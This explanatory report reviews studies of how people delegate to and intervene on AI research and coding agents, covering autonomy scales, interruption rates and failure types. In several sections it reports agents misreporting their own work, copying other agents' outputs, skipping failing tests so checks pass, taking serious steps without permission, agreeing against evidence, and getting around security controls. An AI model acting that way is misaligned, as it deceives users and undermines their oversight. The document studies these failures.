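# How people alternate between hands-on intervention and hands-off delegation when working with AI research agents

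## What do hands-on and hands-off mean when an AI agent does research?

An AI research agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out several steps of a research task on its own. Given a question and a folder of data, it can search the literature, write and run code, fix errors and draft a paper about the result. Some developers build agents only for research. Other people add written rules about scientific method to a general coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes this second approach in mathematics and machine learning. In the longest session, the agent worked for more than 20 hours without human intervention, sending experiments to several machines.

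*Delegation* means giving an agent a piece of work to carry out without step-by-step direction. *Intervention* means any human act that changes or stops the agent's work after it has begun. A hands-off researcher delegates large pieces of work and rarely intervenes, while a hands-on researcher delegates small pieces and intervenes often. The same person can work both ways on the same day.

### One question, from brief to write-up

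In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same dataset and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu later gave the same data to AI agents that worked without human oversight (*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 2026). A social scientist could instead give the task to an agent and stay available to intervene.

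The work starts with a brief that gives the question, the data, any background, and what would count as an answer. In the workflow that Zimmer and colleagues recommend, the agent then asks about anything unclear. For example, it might ask whether a dismissal for a second yellow card counts as a red. This is an *agent-initiated stop*, a pause the agent chooses to make to ask a question or offer a choice. Next, the agent writes a plan and waits for the researcher to approve or edit it. This is a *checkpoint*, a point fixed in advance where work waits for a human decision.

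A literature search is harder to delegate than it looks. *Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026), an overview written for pathologists, reports that models that search the web invent fewer references than models that do not. But roughly a quarter to a half of the web-searching models' citations point to a real source, on the right topic, that does not support the specific claim. A researcher who only checks that the references exist will miss these errors.

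Next comes the design, which covers which players to include, which of their characteristics to adjust for, and what to do about missing data. The researcher can change any of this by editing a line of the plan. Once the agent is writing code, it works in turns. A *turn* is the stretch of agent work between one human message and the agent's next stop, and it can last a few seconds or all night. During a turn, the agent may issue an *approval request*, a pause in which it asks permission for one action, such as installing a statistics package. Only a refusal counts as an intervention, since approval leaves the agent's course unchanged. Researchers who tire of the requests can switch on *auto-approve*, a setting that lets the agent act without asking. They can still stop the agent in the middle of a turn, which is an *interruption*, if they see it doing something like deleting every player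 who lacks a skin-tone rating.

The analysis brings a different sort of decision. Some competent analysts would adjust the statistical model for a player's position on the field, and others wouldn't. This is a *judgement call*, a research decision with more than one defensible answer. If the researcher adopts the option the agent prefers, that is *deference*. Deference may be sensible, but it can also happen without the researcher noticing, because the agent can make the choice without raising the question.

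Finally there is a draft to review. Reading it changes nothing by itself. Sending the agent back to rerun the model without goalkeepers does.

Some developers build these moments into the software. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research pipeline with seven settings for human involvement. Full-Auto never stops for human input, Gate-Only stops at literature screening, experiment design and final quality review, and Step-by-Step requires approval at every stage. The pipeline also adapts to its user, pausing more at stages where the researcher often overrides it and skipping the pause where the researcher nearly always approves. A weakness of this design is that a researcher who approves everything because they have stopped reading will get fewer and fewer chances to object.

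### Capability, freedom and supervision

How capable an agent is, how much it may do without asking, and how closely anyone is watching it are three different things, though they are easy to confuse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates capability from autonomy, which it defines as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre agent can have a lot of autonomy on a simple, well-bounded task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, makes the same distinction and treats benchmark performance as the mark of capability.

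Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. The distinction is useful because a researcher can restrain an agent by limiting what it can do, without watching it. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran 150 Claude Code agents on the same stock-market data, each in an isolated container where it could read the data but not alter it. In trial runs without the isolation, agents had found and copied one another's outputs.

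Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure autonomy that makes it hard to separate from capability. They would run an agent alone, then add human help in steps until it passes some threshold of success, and infer its level of autonomy from the help it needed. A better model with the same settings would count as more autonomous, so the test seems to measure how much help an agent needs rather than how much freedom its user has granted.

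Supervision also varies separately. With the same auto-approve setting, one researcher may read every line as it appears while another leaves the agent unattended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and lists several ways to oversee an agent: checkpoints where it waits for approval, monitoring while it works, review of actions in batches, and oversight with the help of other AI systems.

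Usage records give only partial evidence of how hands-on people are. In a 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic could see individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models, but could not reconstruct how those actions fitted together. For Claude Code, its own product, it could follow whole sessions, including how long the agent ran without human intervention and what triggered interruptions. Even a complete record of a session shows when somebody stepped in but not whether anybody was reading in between.

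### Levels of automation

Engineers worked on these questions long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and described a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to implement. At level 2 the computer works out the options, and at level 3 it also suggests one. At level 5 it selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, which is how an approval request works. At level 6 it selects an action and gives the human time to stop it. At level 7 it does the whole job and must report what it did. At level 10 it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the human.

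The same line of research distinguished sharing control, where a person and the computer work on one task at the same time, from trading control, where the person hands the task over completely and may take it back later. Alternating between delegation and intervention is mostly trading control, though a researcher who edits the methods section while the agent draws the figures is sharing it.

Research is hard to describe on a single scale because one project contains very different kinds of work. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lets the level differ between four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the red-card study, the researcher might let the agent collect papers and fit forty models unsupervised, keep the choice of the main model, and require approval before the agent sends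 anything off the laptop. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the original list.

Recent reports from AI developers support this for one kind of research, building AI models. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, includes nine core contributors' ratings of how autonomous AI agents were on 11 types of task. Experimentation and deployment reached level 4 of 5, at which the agent plans and iterates within objectives that people set. The design of model architectures and learning algorithms was generally at level 2 and never rose above 3. These ratings are the developers' own impressions of the agents' independence and don't measure the quality of the work.

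Aggregate figures can hide such differences. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and at least "collaborates" on more than 90%, with no measured part fully autonomous. Anthropic published only these overall shares, so readers can't tell which tasks make up the 26%. The paper therefore calls for figures by type of task.

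### Five roles in one afternoon

Feng and colleagues build their own scale around what the user does. It has five roles, in order of increasing freedom for the agent.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request, and suggests actions without taking them unasked | Plans and directs the whole job |
| Collaborator | Plans with the user and works on its own share | Edits the plan and the work directly, or takes over |
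| Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
| Approver | Works alone except at obstacles and consequential actions | Supplies a password, says yes or no |
| Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the activity log, or switches the agent off |

The difference between consultant and approver is subtle but matters for judgement calls. In the paper's example, the agent asks both users about the format of a report. It asks the consultant what the report needs to do. When it asks the approver, it has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks only for confirmation. The approver can refuse and see alternatives, but starts from the agent's choice.

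One person can take on all five roles in one afternoon. At one o'clock the social scientist is an operator, cleaning the red-card data by hand while the agent completes lines of code. An hour later they are a collaborator, writing down hypotheses while the agent summarises earlier studies. By three they are a consultant, as the agent runs the models and asks which leagues to treat as comparable. At four they are an approver, and the agent works through robustness checks, stopping only for permission to download a package. Then the researcher goes to a meeting and follows the log on a phone, an observer in practice even though they could still type a message. At half past five they notice a coefficient that makes no sense, stop the agent and go back to the code themselves.

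Feng and colleagues attach these levels to the design of an agent. With an agent built strictly for observers, the researcher could still have shut everything down at half past five, but could not have corrected the agent and let it continue. Coding agents that run in a terminal are more flexible. Zimmer and colleagues note that the researcher can inspect progress, redirect the work or stop it at any moment, and can use different levels of AI involvement for different tasks in one project. They also regard periodic correction as a normal part of working with a highly autonomous agent. So frequent intervention doesn't reliably show that someone delegates little, because a researcher who delegates a lot has more to correct.

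### Why research is harder to hand over than most code

Much of the evidence about how people work with agents comes from programming, where people have the advantage of compilers and automated tests that can check whether the code runs and does what they specified. Lotz and Wenzel argue that agents save the most effort in these conditions, where a machine can check the result against a criterion set beforehand. The human then checks the criterion itself, for instance whether a test that the agent wrote checks the right thing. They compare this with a laboratory analyser, which technicians validate once against reference standards and then use without rechecking it every time. But a research agent gets a different task with every call, and how to validate such a system is still an open problem.

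Automated checks exist for some research, such as formal proofs, but not for some coding work, such as making a website look good. Where checks exist, users can find out fairly quickly how far to rely on an agent. This makes it easier to reach *calibrated trust*, which means relying on the agent only as much as its reliability on the task justifies. In the red-card study, nobody has an answer key, and checking an analysis properly may take about as long as doing it.

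Better checking would help with some of this. Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets by agents running on models from 2025. An AI auditor rejected about a third of them for errors such as made-up results or estimating the wrong quantity. Some agents had been told to look for a favourable result, but the auditor still rejected 23% of the analyses done under neutral instructions. The analyses that passed still disagreed, and on a question about television news and political views, they differed even on the direction of the effect.

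Gao and Xiao traced this kind of disagreement to particular judgement calls, which they call forks. One of their six hypotheses concerned the trend in trading volume. The middle half of the 150 agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and 95% of the variation came from whether an agent had measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most a quarter of a point. Both measures are legitimate, so no test could have shown which was right. Written reviews by other AI systems left the overall spread of estimates almost unchanged. Each of the two Claude models in the experiment also consistently favoured particular measures, so a researcher who leaves such a choice to the agent may in effect be making it by picking a model.

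The wording of the brief also affects what an agent concludes. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for results that supported it. The share that declared the hypothesis supported differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Just describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a stronger effect of belief. Across four fields, agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. The two experiments used different instructions and questions, so the effect of a mild hint in a brief is uncertain. The effect of an explicit request for supporting evidence is clearer, and a researcher can make that request in the first message and never intervene afterward.

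## How often do people step in, and what makes them do it?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions between people and AI agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly all the work in its Claude Code sessions was programming. It also includes a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending an email) by agents that customers built, and nearly half of these calls were for software engineering.

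### Most turns last less than a minute

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models explain all of the increase. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it harder tasks, and the software improved. Turn length is only a rough measure of independence, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

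More recent records look similar. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, dated January to September 2026, from 589 open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn took about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The length of the longest turns fluctuated over those months, without the steady growth that Anthropic saw in late 2025. The two groups of users are different, so the lower median doesn't mean turns have become shorter.

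Most work with coding agents is therefore a series of quick exchanges. Zimmer and colleagues describe a session in mathematics and machine learning research that lasted more than 20 hours, which is far outside both ranges.

People interrupt a small share of turns. Anthropic found that users who had completed about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Baumann and colleagues found a rate of 4.5% overall, which stayed roughly flat from January to September.

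### Why auto-approve and interruptions rise together

Anthropic found that experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

This makes sense because users can object in different ways at each setting. Suppose the agent is about to delete a folder that the user needs. With approval requests on, the user sees the request and refuses. That intervention doesn't count as an interruption, because the agent had already paused. With auto-approve on, the user can save the folder only by stopping the agent in the middle of its turn, which does count as an interruption. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every action in advance, and instead monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

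Among the customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. It couldn't check the second idea because it can't see how long its customers' users have been working with agents.

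There are several other explanations for the trends in Claude Code, and some of them are hard to rule out.

Anthropic acknowledges that default settings may account for part of the rise in auto-approve. According to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files unless the user turns this off. All new users therefore start out approving actions, whatever they would prefer. Some of the rise may just be people finding the setting or getting tired of clicking.

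The experienced users may also be unusual people. Anthropic's curves include only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and it published the study on February 18, 2026, so reaching 750 sessions took an average of about five a day. People who use a coding agent this heavily may have liked auto-approve from their first week, in which case the curve would rise even if nobody changed their habits. Comparing heavy users with their own earlier sessions would test this, but the published curves don't do so. They also show auto-approve and interruptions separately, so they don't establish that sessions with auto-approve have more interruptions.

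Counting interruptions per turn is also a problem because a longer turn gives the user more time to find a reason to stop it. If experienced users' turns last twice as long and they interrupt just as often per minute, their rate per turn will roughly double even if they watch no more closely. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

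The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and newcomers tend to grant the agent less freedom, which could hide a change among established users. The models changed too, so people were using a different agent by their 750th session than in their first. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions per session can fall while the interruption rate rises, because a session contains many turns and an intervention need not be an interruption.

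Labelling errors are a smaller problem for these two trends, since software can log auto-approve and interruptions directly. They matter more for the 87% and 67% figures, because Claude labelled how complex each task was and whether a human was involved. When Anthropic checked these labels, the "no human involved" labels were nearly always correct, but Claude sometimes labelled a human as involved when none was. Both figures are therefore upper limits. The true gap could be larger or smaller than 20 points if this error was more common on one kind of task.

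The newer data support part of Anthropic's explanation. Baumann and colleagues measured how much of the code developers finally saved came from the agent. Sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of that code rose from under 20% of all sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Interruptions did not fall over that period, so it seems that programmers can hand over nearly all the writing and still step in about as often as before. But interruptions didn't rise either, and the study doesn't track users as they gain experience, so whether experience itself makes people interrupt more remains open.

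### Most interventions come after the agent has stopped

When people correct a coding agent, they usually let it finish and then tell it what went wrong, rather than interrupting it. Baumann and colleagues call this pushback and found it in about 46% of the messages users sent, roughly ten times the rate of interruptions. Pushback includes corrections, refusals and reports that something doesn't work. These are interventions whenever they change what the agent does next.

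The 46% depends a lot on what counts as pushback. Baumann and colleagues instructed their labelling model not to count messages like "why did you use a list here?" *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, sorts pushback into corrections, rejections, interruptions and redirections. It counts a question that doubts the agent's choice as a correction, so it could well label the same message as pushback. Baumann and colleagues' model also made mistakes. It agreed with human experts on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases.

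A stricter definition gives a much lower rate. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions for breakdowns between developer and agent that became visible when the developer objected. A language model picked out possible cases and quoted the evidence for each. A second check removed nearly half, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine. The rate was 0.05 breakdowns per user message when people ran the agent in a terminal and 0.13 when they used it inside a code editor. About a quarter of the sessions came from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

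Depending on the definition, programmers step in on between one in twenty turns and nearly one in two. All of these figures leave out some interventions. If a developer fixes the agent's code by hand without mentioning it, the fix won't appear in the conversation log. And if they give up on the agent's work entirely, the session may be missing from *SWE-chat*, which includes only sessions that developers save alongside their code.

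### What people object to

Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons for each. These were the most common.

| Why people interrupted Claude Code | Share | Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
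| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before an action | 11% |

About a third of the interruptions fall outside the five reasons on the left. The reasons are a model's guesses from the transcripts, because nobody asked the users why they stopped the agent. Many of them have nothing to do with a mistake. In 14% of cases, the person either already had what they needed or wanted to do the next part themselves. The largest category combines cases where the agent made an error with cases where it lacked something that only the user knew.

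For research, the most interesting entry is the first one on the right, where the agent offers a choice between approaches. This lets the person make a judgement call that they might otherwise never have seen. It is unclear how often this happens. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupted more often than the agent asked, which it did in only about 3% of turns. The gap might arise because they seem to have counted only uses of a special question-asking tool, whereas Anthropic's categories include pauses to wait for test results or a password, but neither study settles this. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

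People often interrupt an agent when it has finished planning and is about to start making changes, which is when changing direction is easiest. Claude Code has a planning mode, in which it works out an approach before changing any files. In *SWE-chat*, leaving this mode accounts for only 0.1% of tool calls, but it was the last thing the agent did before 14.7% of interruptions. Some of these may be users rejecting a plan at a checkpoint, which the logs record as an interruption.

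Tang and colleagues classify the errors in more detail, with some cases falling into more than one category. Most often, in 38% of cases, the agent broke an explicit rule. One developer, for example, asked for a minimal change to a database and got a complete migration procedure. In 27% of cases, the agent misread what the developer wanted, often because the request left something important open. In 23%, it misreported its own work, such as by saying that a feature was finished when it still failed. Faulty code came fourth, at 18%.

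Broken rules made up 49% of breakdowns in terminals and 32% in code editors, while faulty code was much more common in editors. People tend to use terminals for larger, more independent jobs, so the type of intervention may depend on how much they delegate. But the two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

Most breakdowns wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust but didn't damage anything. Only 9% of breakdowns had a visible ending in the log. Of these, 91% ended after the developer objected, and 3% because the agent corrected itself. The 3% doesn't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the study includes a breakdown only if the developer objected to it, which leaves out every mistake the agent fixed before the developer objected.

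People who use agents to browse the web step in for similar reasons. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people aged 20 to 30 each completed 20 tasks with an agent in their browser. Half the tasks were standard, such as finding a flight within a budget, and participants chose the other half themselves. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. The standard tasks took 8.7 steps on average, of which people carried out 1.6 themselves.

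Participants said they stepped in when the agent clicked on the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop, ignored a requirement such as a maximum price, or reached a page that was too complicated for it. Sometimes they didn't know what to ask for until they saw the agent get it wrong. For example, someone who wanted toothpaste might mention the brand only after the agent had picked a different one. Others took over before anything had gone wrong because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo. The agent was built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so some of the practical problems, such as trouble with drop-down menus, may be less common now.

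### Four ways of sharing control

In the same web study, Guo and colleagues tried to describe each person's style of supervision with four measures. One example to illustrate them is a ten-step task in which the agent takes the first four steps, the person takes the fifth and sixth, and the agent finishes.

- Frequency is the number of interventions divided by all steps, which is 1/10 here.
- Intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps, which is 2/8.
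- Position is how far through the task the human steps come on average, which is 0.55.
- The handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent takes over again. Here it is 1.

A standard clustering method sorted the 20 participants into four groups. Hands-off users almost never intervened. Hands-on users intervened often, fairly late in the task, and passed control back and forth. Collaborative users intervened selectively and early, and consistently gave control back. Takeover users rarely intervened, usually did so near the end, and then tended to finish the task themselves.

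The distinction between the last two groups is useful because stepping in to steer the agent is very different from giving up on it. It's less clear that there are exactly four types of user, because the researchers set the method to produce four groups, and with only 20 people, the groups averaged five people each.

They also trained models to predict, before each step, whether the user was about to intervene, which proved difficult. The paper reports that training raised accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, but the untrained models did very badly, and one predicted an intervention at almost every step. After training, the better model was right on 85.3% of steps. Never predicting an intervention would be equally accurate, because users left the agent alone on 85.3% of steps. Based on its precision and recall, the trained model caught about 8 of the 37 interventions in the test, with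 about 8 false alarms.

The researchers then built an agent that paused for the user only when a model predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people tried it, four of whom had taken part before. Their average ratings across six questions were 36.8% better than the original group's ratings of the earlier agent. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that predicting interventions caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't assign people to the two agents at random and most of those rating the new one had never used the old one.

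### Why people who see a problem may still leave the agent alone

People don't always step in when an agent makes an error. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied professional designers who worked with an agent in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. The designers could see each change the agent made and edit the same page while it worked.

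In a first study with ten designers, the agent couldn't distinguish the designers' edits from its own and sometimes undid them. Designers who experienced this avoided intervening while the agent was running, even when they could see where it needed help. So a low rate of intervention may mean that people are satisfied, or that they have learned that stepping in makes things worse.

The researchers then built a second agent, Cleo, that tracked a designer's edits and adjusted its plan to fit them. Twelve designers used it for two tasks, and the next day they watched recordings of their sessions and explained what they had been doing. Of the 255 turns, designers watched the agent during 70% and left it to work while they did something else during 69%. They could do both in the same turn. They worked alongside it in 34%, gave it new spoken instructions in 27% and stopped it in 7%.

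Not all of this counts as intervention. For example, a designer who copies a half-finished page to edit elsewhere hasn't changed what the agent does. The rates would probably be lower in everyday work, because the participants were trying an unfamiliar tool in a study and could see everything it did.

Son and colleagues identified six triggers that led people to act while they were watching.

| Trigger | Share of turns |
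|---|---|
| The quality of the work dropped | 15.3% |
| The designer thought of a new task for the agent | 15.3% |
| The designer wanted to see or use results sooner | 14.5% |
| The agent interpreted the task in an unintended way | 10.6% |
| The work was ready for fine adjustments | 9.8% |
| The unfinished work gave the designer a new idea | 4.3% |

Only two of these involve the agent doing something wrong. Better agents should reduce those two, but they may not reduce the others. For example, a designer may only realise that they want a different layout when they see a half-finished page. The same could happen to a researcher who looks at the first graph of their data, although this study doesn't test that.

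Whether a trigger led to action, and to which action, depended on four other things.

The first was whether the designer knew what the agent could do. Designers who didn't know often kept watching even when they noticed a problem, because they wanted to see how well the agent could manage alone. This suggests that people who are new to an agent may deliberately let mistakes happen to learn about it. Those mistakes do little harm on a web page, but they could do serious harm in an experiment that can't be repeated.

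Designers' other work also affected whether they stepped in. Those with something more important to do left the agent alone, and some who saw a problem found it too much trouble to correct. Designers tended to make small spacing adjustments directly, because that was easier than describing them, and to give spoken instructions when words were easier. They also considered whether intervening would help, and stopped the agent if they thought it couldn't do the task anyway.

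The study covered only 12 people over two days, so its percentages are weak evidence. Its main contribution is people's reasons, because logs of coding sessions can't show why someone decided not to intervene.

### Failures that people don't notice

People can only respond to problems they notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what users complain about and which problems are hardest to see. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, from January 2025 to June 2026. Most of the activity was about coding. Using a language model, they found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, which they sorted into 23 categories and seven groups.

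| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | Takes a serious step without asking |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
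| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals one customer's data to another |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skips a failing test so that the tests pass |

The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was about agents that kept running without making progress. Users also complained more often about agents that took serious steps without asking (4.2%) than about agents that asked too often (1.2%).

These shares show how often people post about each kind of failure, not how often they experience it. To compare the two, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, of whom 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. Each participant read short scenarios based on five of the categories and said whether they had experienced that kind of failure. How often participants had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit. For example, 15 of 17 had seen an agent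 agree with them against the evidence, yet this accounted for only 1.4% of the failures in the posts. Memory was also a poor guide, since only about half of the participants described a specific failure when asked at the start to recall a case where an agent had let them down.

This may help explain a disagreement between the two largest studies of failures. In the Reddit posts, the share of complaints about instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% over 18 months. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the share of breakdowns that involved a broken rule rose over much of the same period. Users may still correct these failures every day but no longer think them worth posting about. The two studies also define their categories differently, so the trends aren't directly comparable.

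Survey participants tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of -0.61 across the 23 categories. For example, they rated getting around a security control as both serious and hard to notice. Participants were judging written scenarios, so the survey doesn't measure how often users actually miss such failures, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category. If the pattern is real, records of intervention will overrepresent slow or stuck agents, which are easy to see, and underrepresent the most serious failures.

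Citations may be an example of this in research. Only 0.8% of the failures described on Reddit involved an agent citing a source that didn't support its claim, but Lotz and Wenzel report that this is common in models that search the web. Part of the gap must be because programmers rarely ask for citations, but many users probably also don't open the sources.

Participants also said how they would respond to each failure, and many of the longer-term changes they proposed were for the next task. The most common, at 36% of proposed changes, was to write better instructions. They proposed restricting the agent's permissions when it had exceeded its authority, and checking its work by hand when it had misreported what it did. Those who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than those who had only read about it, and were more willing to delegate again. The survey recruited people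 who use agents often, so people who had given up on agents after a failure were unlikely to take part. This may explain the difference, though experience may also teach people to cope.

### Triggers that recur

None of these studies recorded interventions in research projects. The closest is the survey by Mittal and colleagues, in which about a third of participants had research jobs, but it doesn't report their answers separately. Five triggers appear in more than one study.

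- The agent breaks an instruction or misunderstands the goal. This appears in coding, web and design work. Some survey participants had experienced it, and Zimmer and colleagues treat periodic correction as normal in mathematics and machine learning research.
- The agent lacks something that the person knows or hasn't yet said. The evidence comes from coding and web tasks.
- The agent gets stuck, runs slowly or does more than the task needs. This appears in coding and web tasks, and survey participants had experienced it too.
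- The work is wrong or not good enough, or the agent's report about it is false. This appears in coding and design, and again in the survey.
- The person has a new idea, changes the requirements or wants to do the next part themselves. The evidence comes from coding and design, and these studies offer none from research.

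## Which stages of research do scientists hand over, and which do they keep?

A simple rule for working with AI research agents is to delegate execution and keep judgement. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reports a laboratory version in which agents do routine work freely but "any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval". An Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions also separates planning decisions from execution decisions, but it covers coding in general, not research specifically.

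The rule that scientists hand over execution and keep judgement fits some stages of research better than others. Many scientists ask AI for ideas, even though coming up with ideas takes judgement, and some refuse to delegate physical work that is mostly execution. Data processing involves many judgement calls, although it looks like execution.

Much of the evidence concerns chatbots, because many scientists don't use agents yet. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March of that year and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

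### What scientists use AI for

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. This share doesn't exactly measure how often they intervened, since a request for clarification may change nothing.

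Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives these figures for three activities, with Anthropic's estimates of the share of researchers' time each takes.

| Activity | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions | Share of researchers' time |
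|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Data gathering | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

Data analysis's share of Claude Code use is about 1.7 times its share of researchers' time, while the share of use that goes to ideas is less than a third of the share of time. Yet the 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, ranked ideas as the most important activity for research results, followed by data gathering.

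This seems to follow the simple rule, but it could have other explanations. Anthropic points out that data gathering often involves physical work, and that people may develop ideas during sessions that its system labels as something else. Some scientists may also prefer to come up with ideas themselves, or think AI is bad at it. Usage records don't show which of these reasons apply.

### Scientists don't agree on a boundary

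For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, researchers at Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences about why they hand over some work and keep the rest. For many, the appeal of agents began with time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and administration. Handing this over could leave more time for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas.

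The interviewers identified five dimensions of trust:

- Validation means that researchers can verify the agent's work.
- Privacy means that the agent protects sensitive information, such as data about people in a study.
- Objectivity means that researchers can recognise bias, for example when a tool retrieves only studies that support a favoured hypothesis.
- Accountability means that it is clear who must verify the findings and stand behind them.
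- Transparency means that researchers can see how the agent reached its answer.

An answer could be correct and still meet none of the last four. For instance, an agent might get the right result after opening confidential files that the researcher never meant to share.

The scientists Ai2 interviewed differed on which research tasks to delegate and which to keep. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. All the participants were in the United States and belonged to a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. They discussed both tools they already used and agents they expected in future. Ai2 describes the study as exploratory, so it is better evidence of the range of scientists'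 views than of how common each view is.

### Ideas

The biologist who refused AI ideas may be in a minority, at least among keen users of AI. In the OpenAI study, 68% of the scientists sent at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas, according to 智东西's Chinese summary, *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). This is compatible with Anthropic's low figures, because a scientist can ask for ideas a few times and then spend months on analysis.

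Scientists who discussed research ideas with ChatGPT usually brought a question or idea of their own. They supplied a specific question in about 35% of the messages about ideas, asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea in about 36%, and asked it to propose a research question in about 23%. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often asked for proposals while still exploring directions, and typically supplied the question or idea themselves once they were developing something specific.

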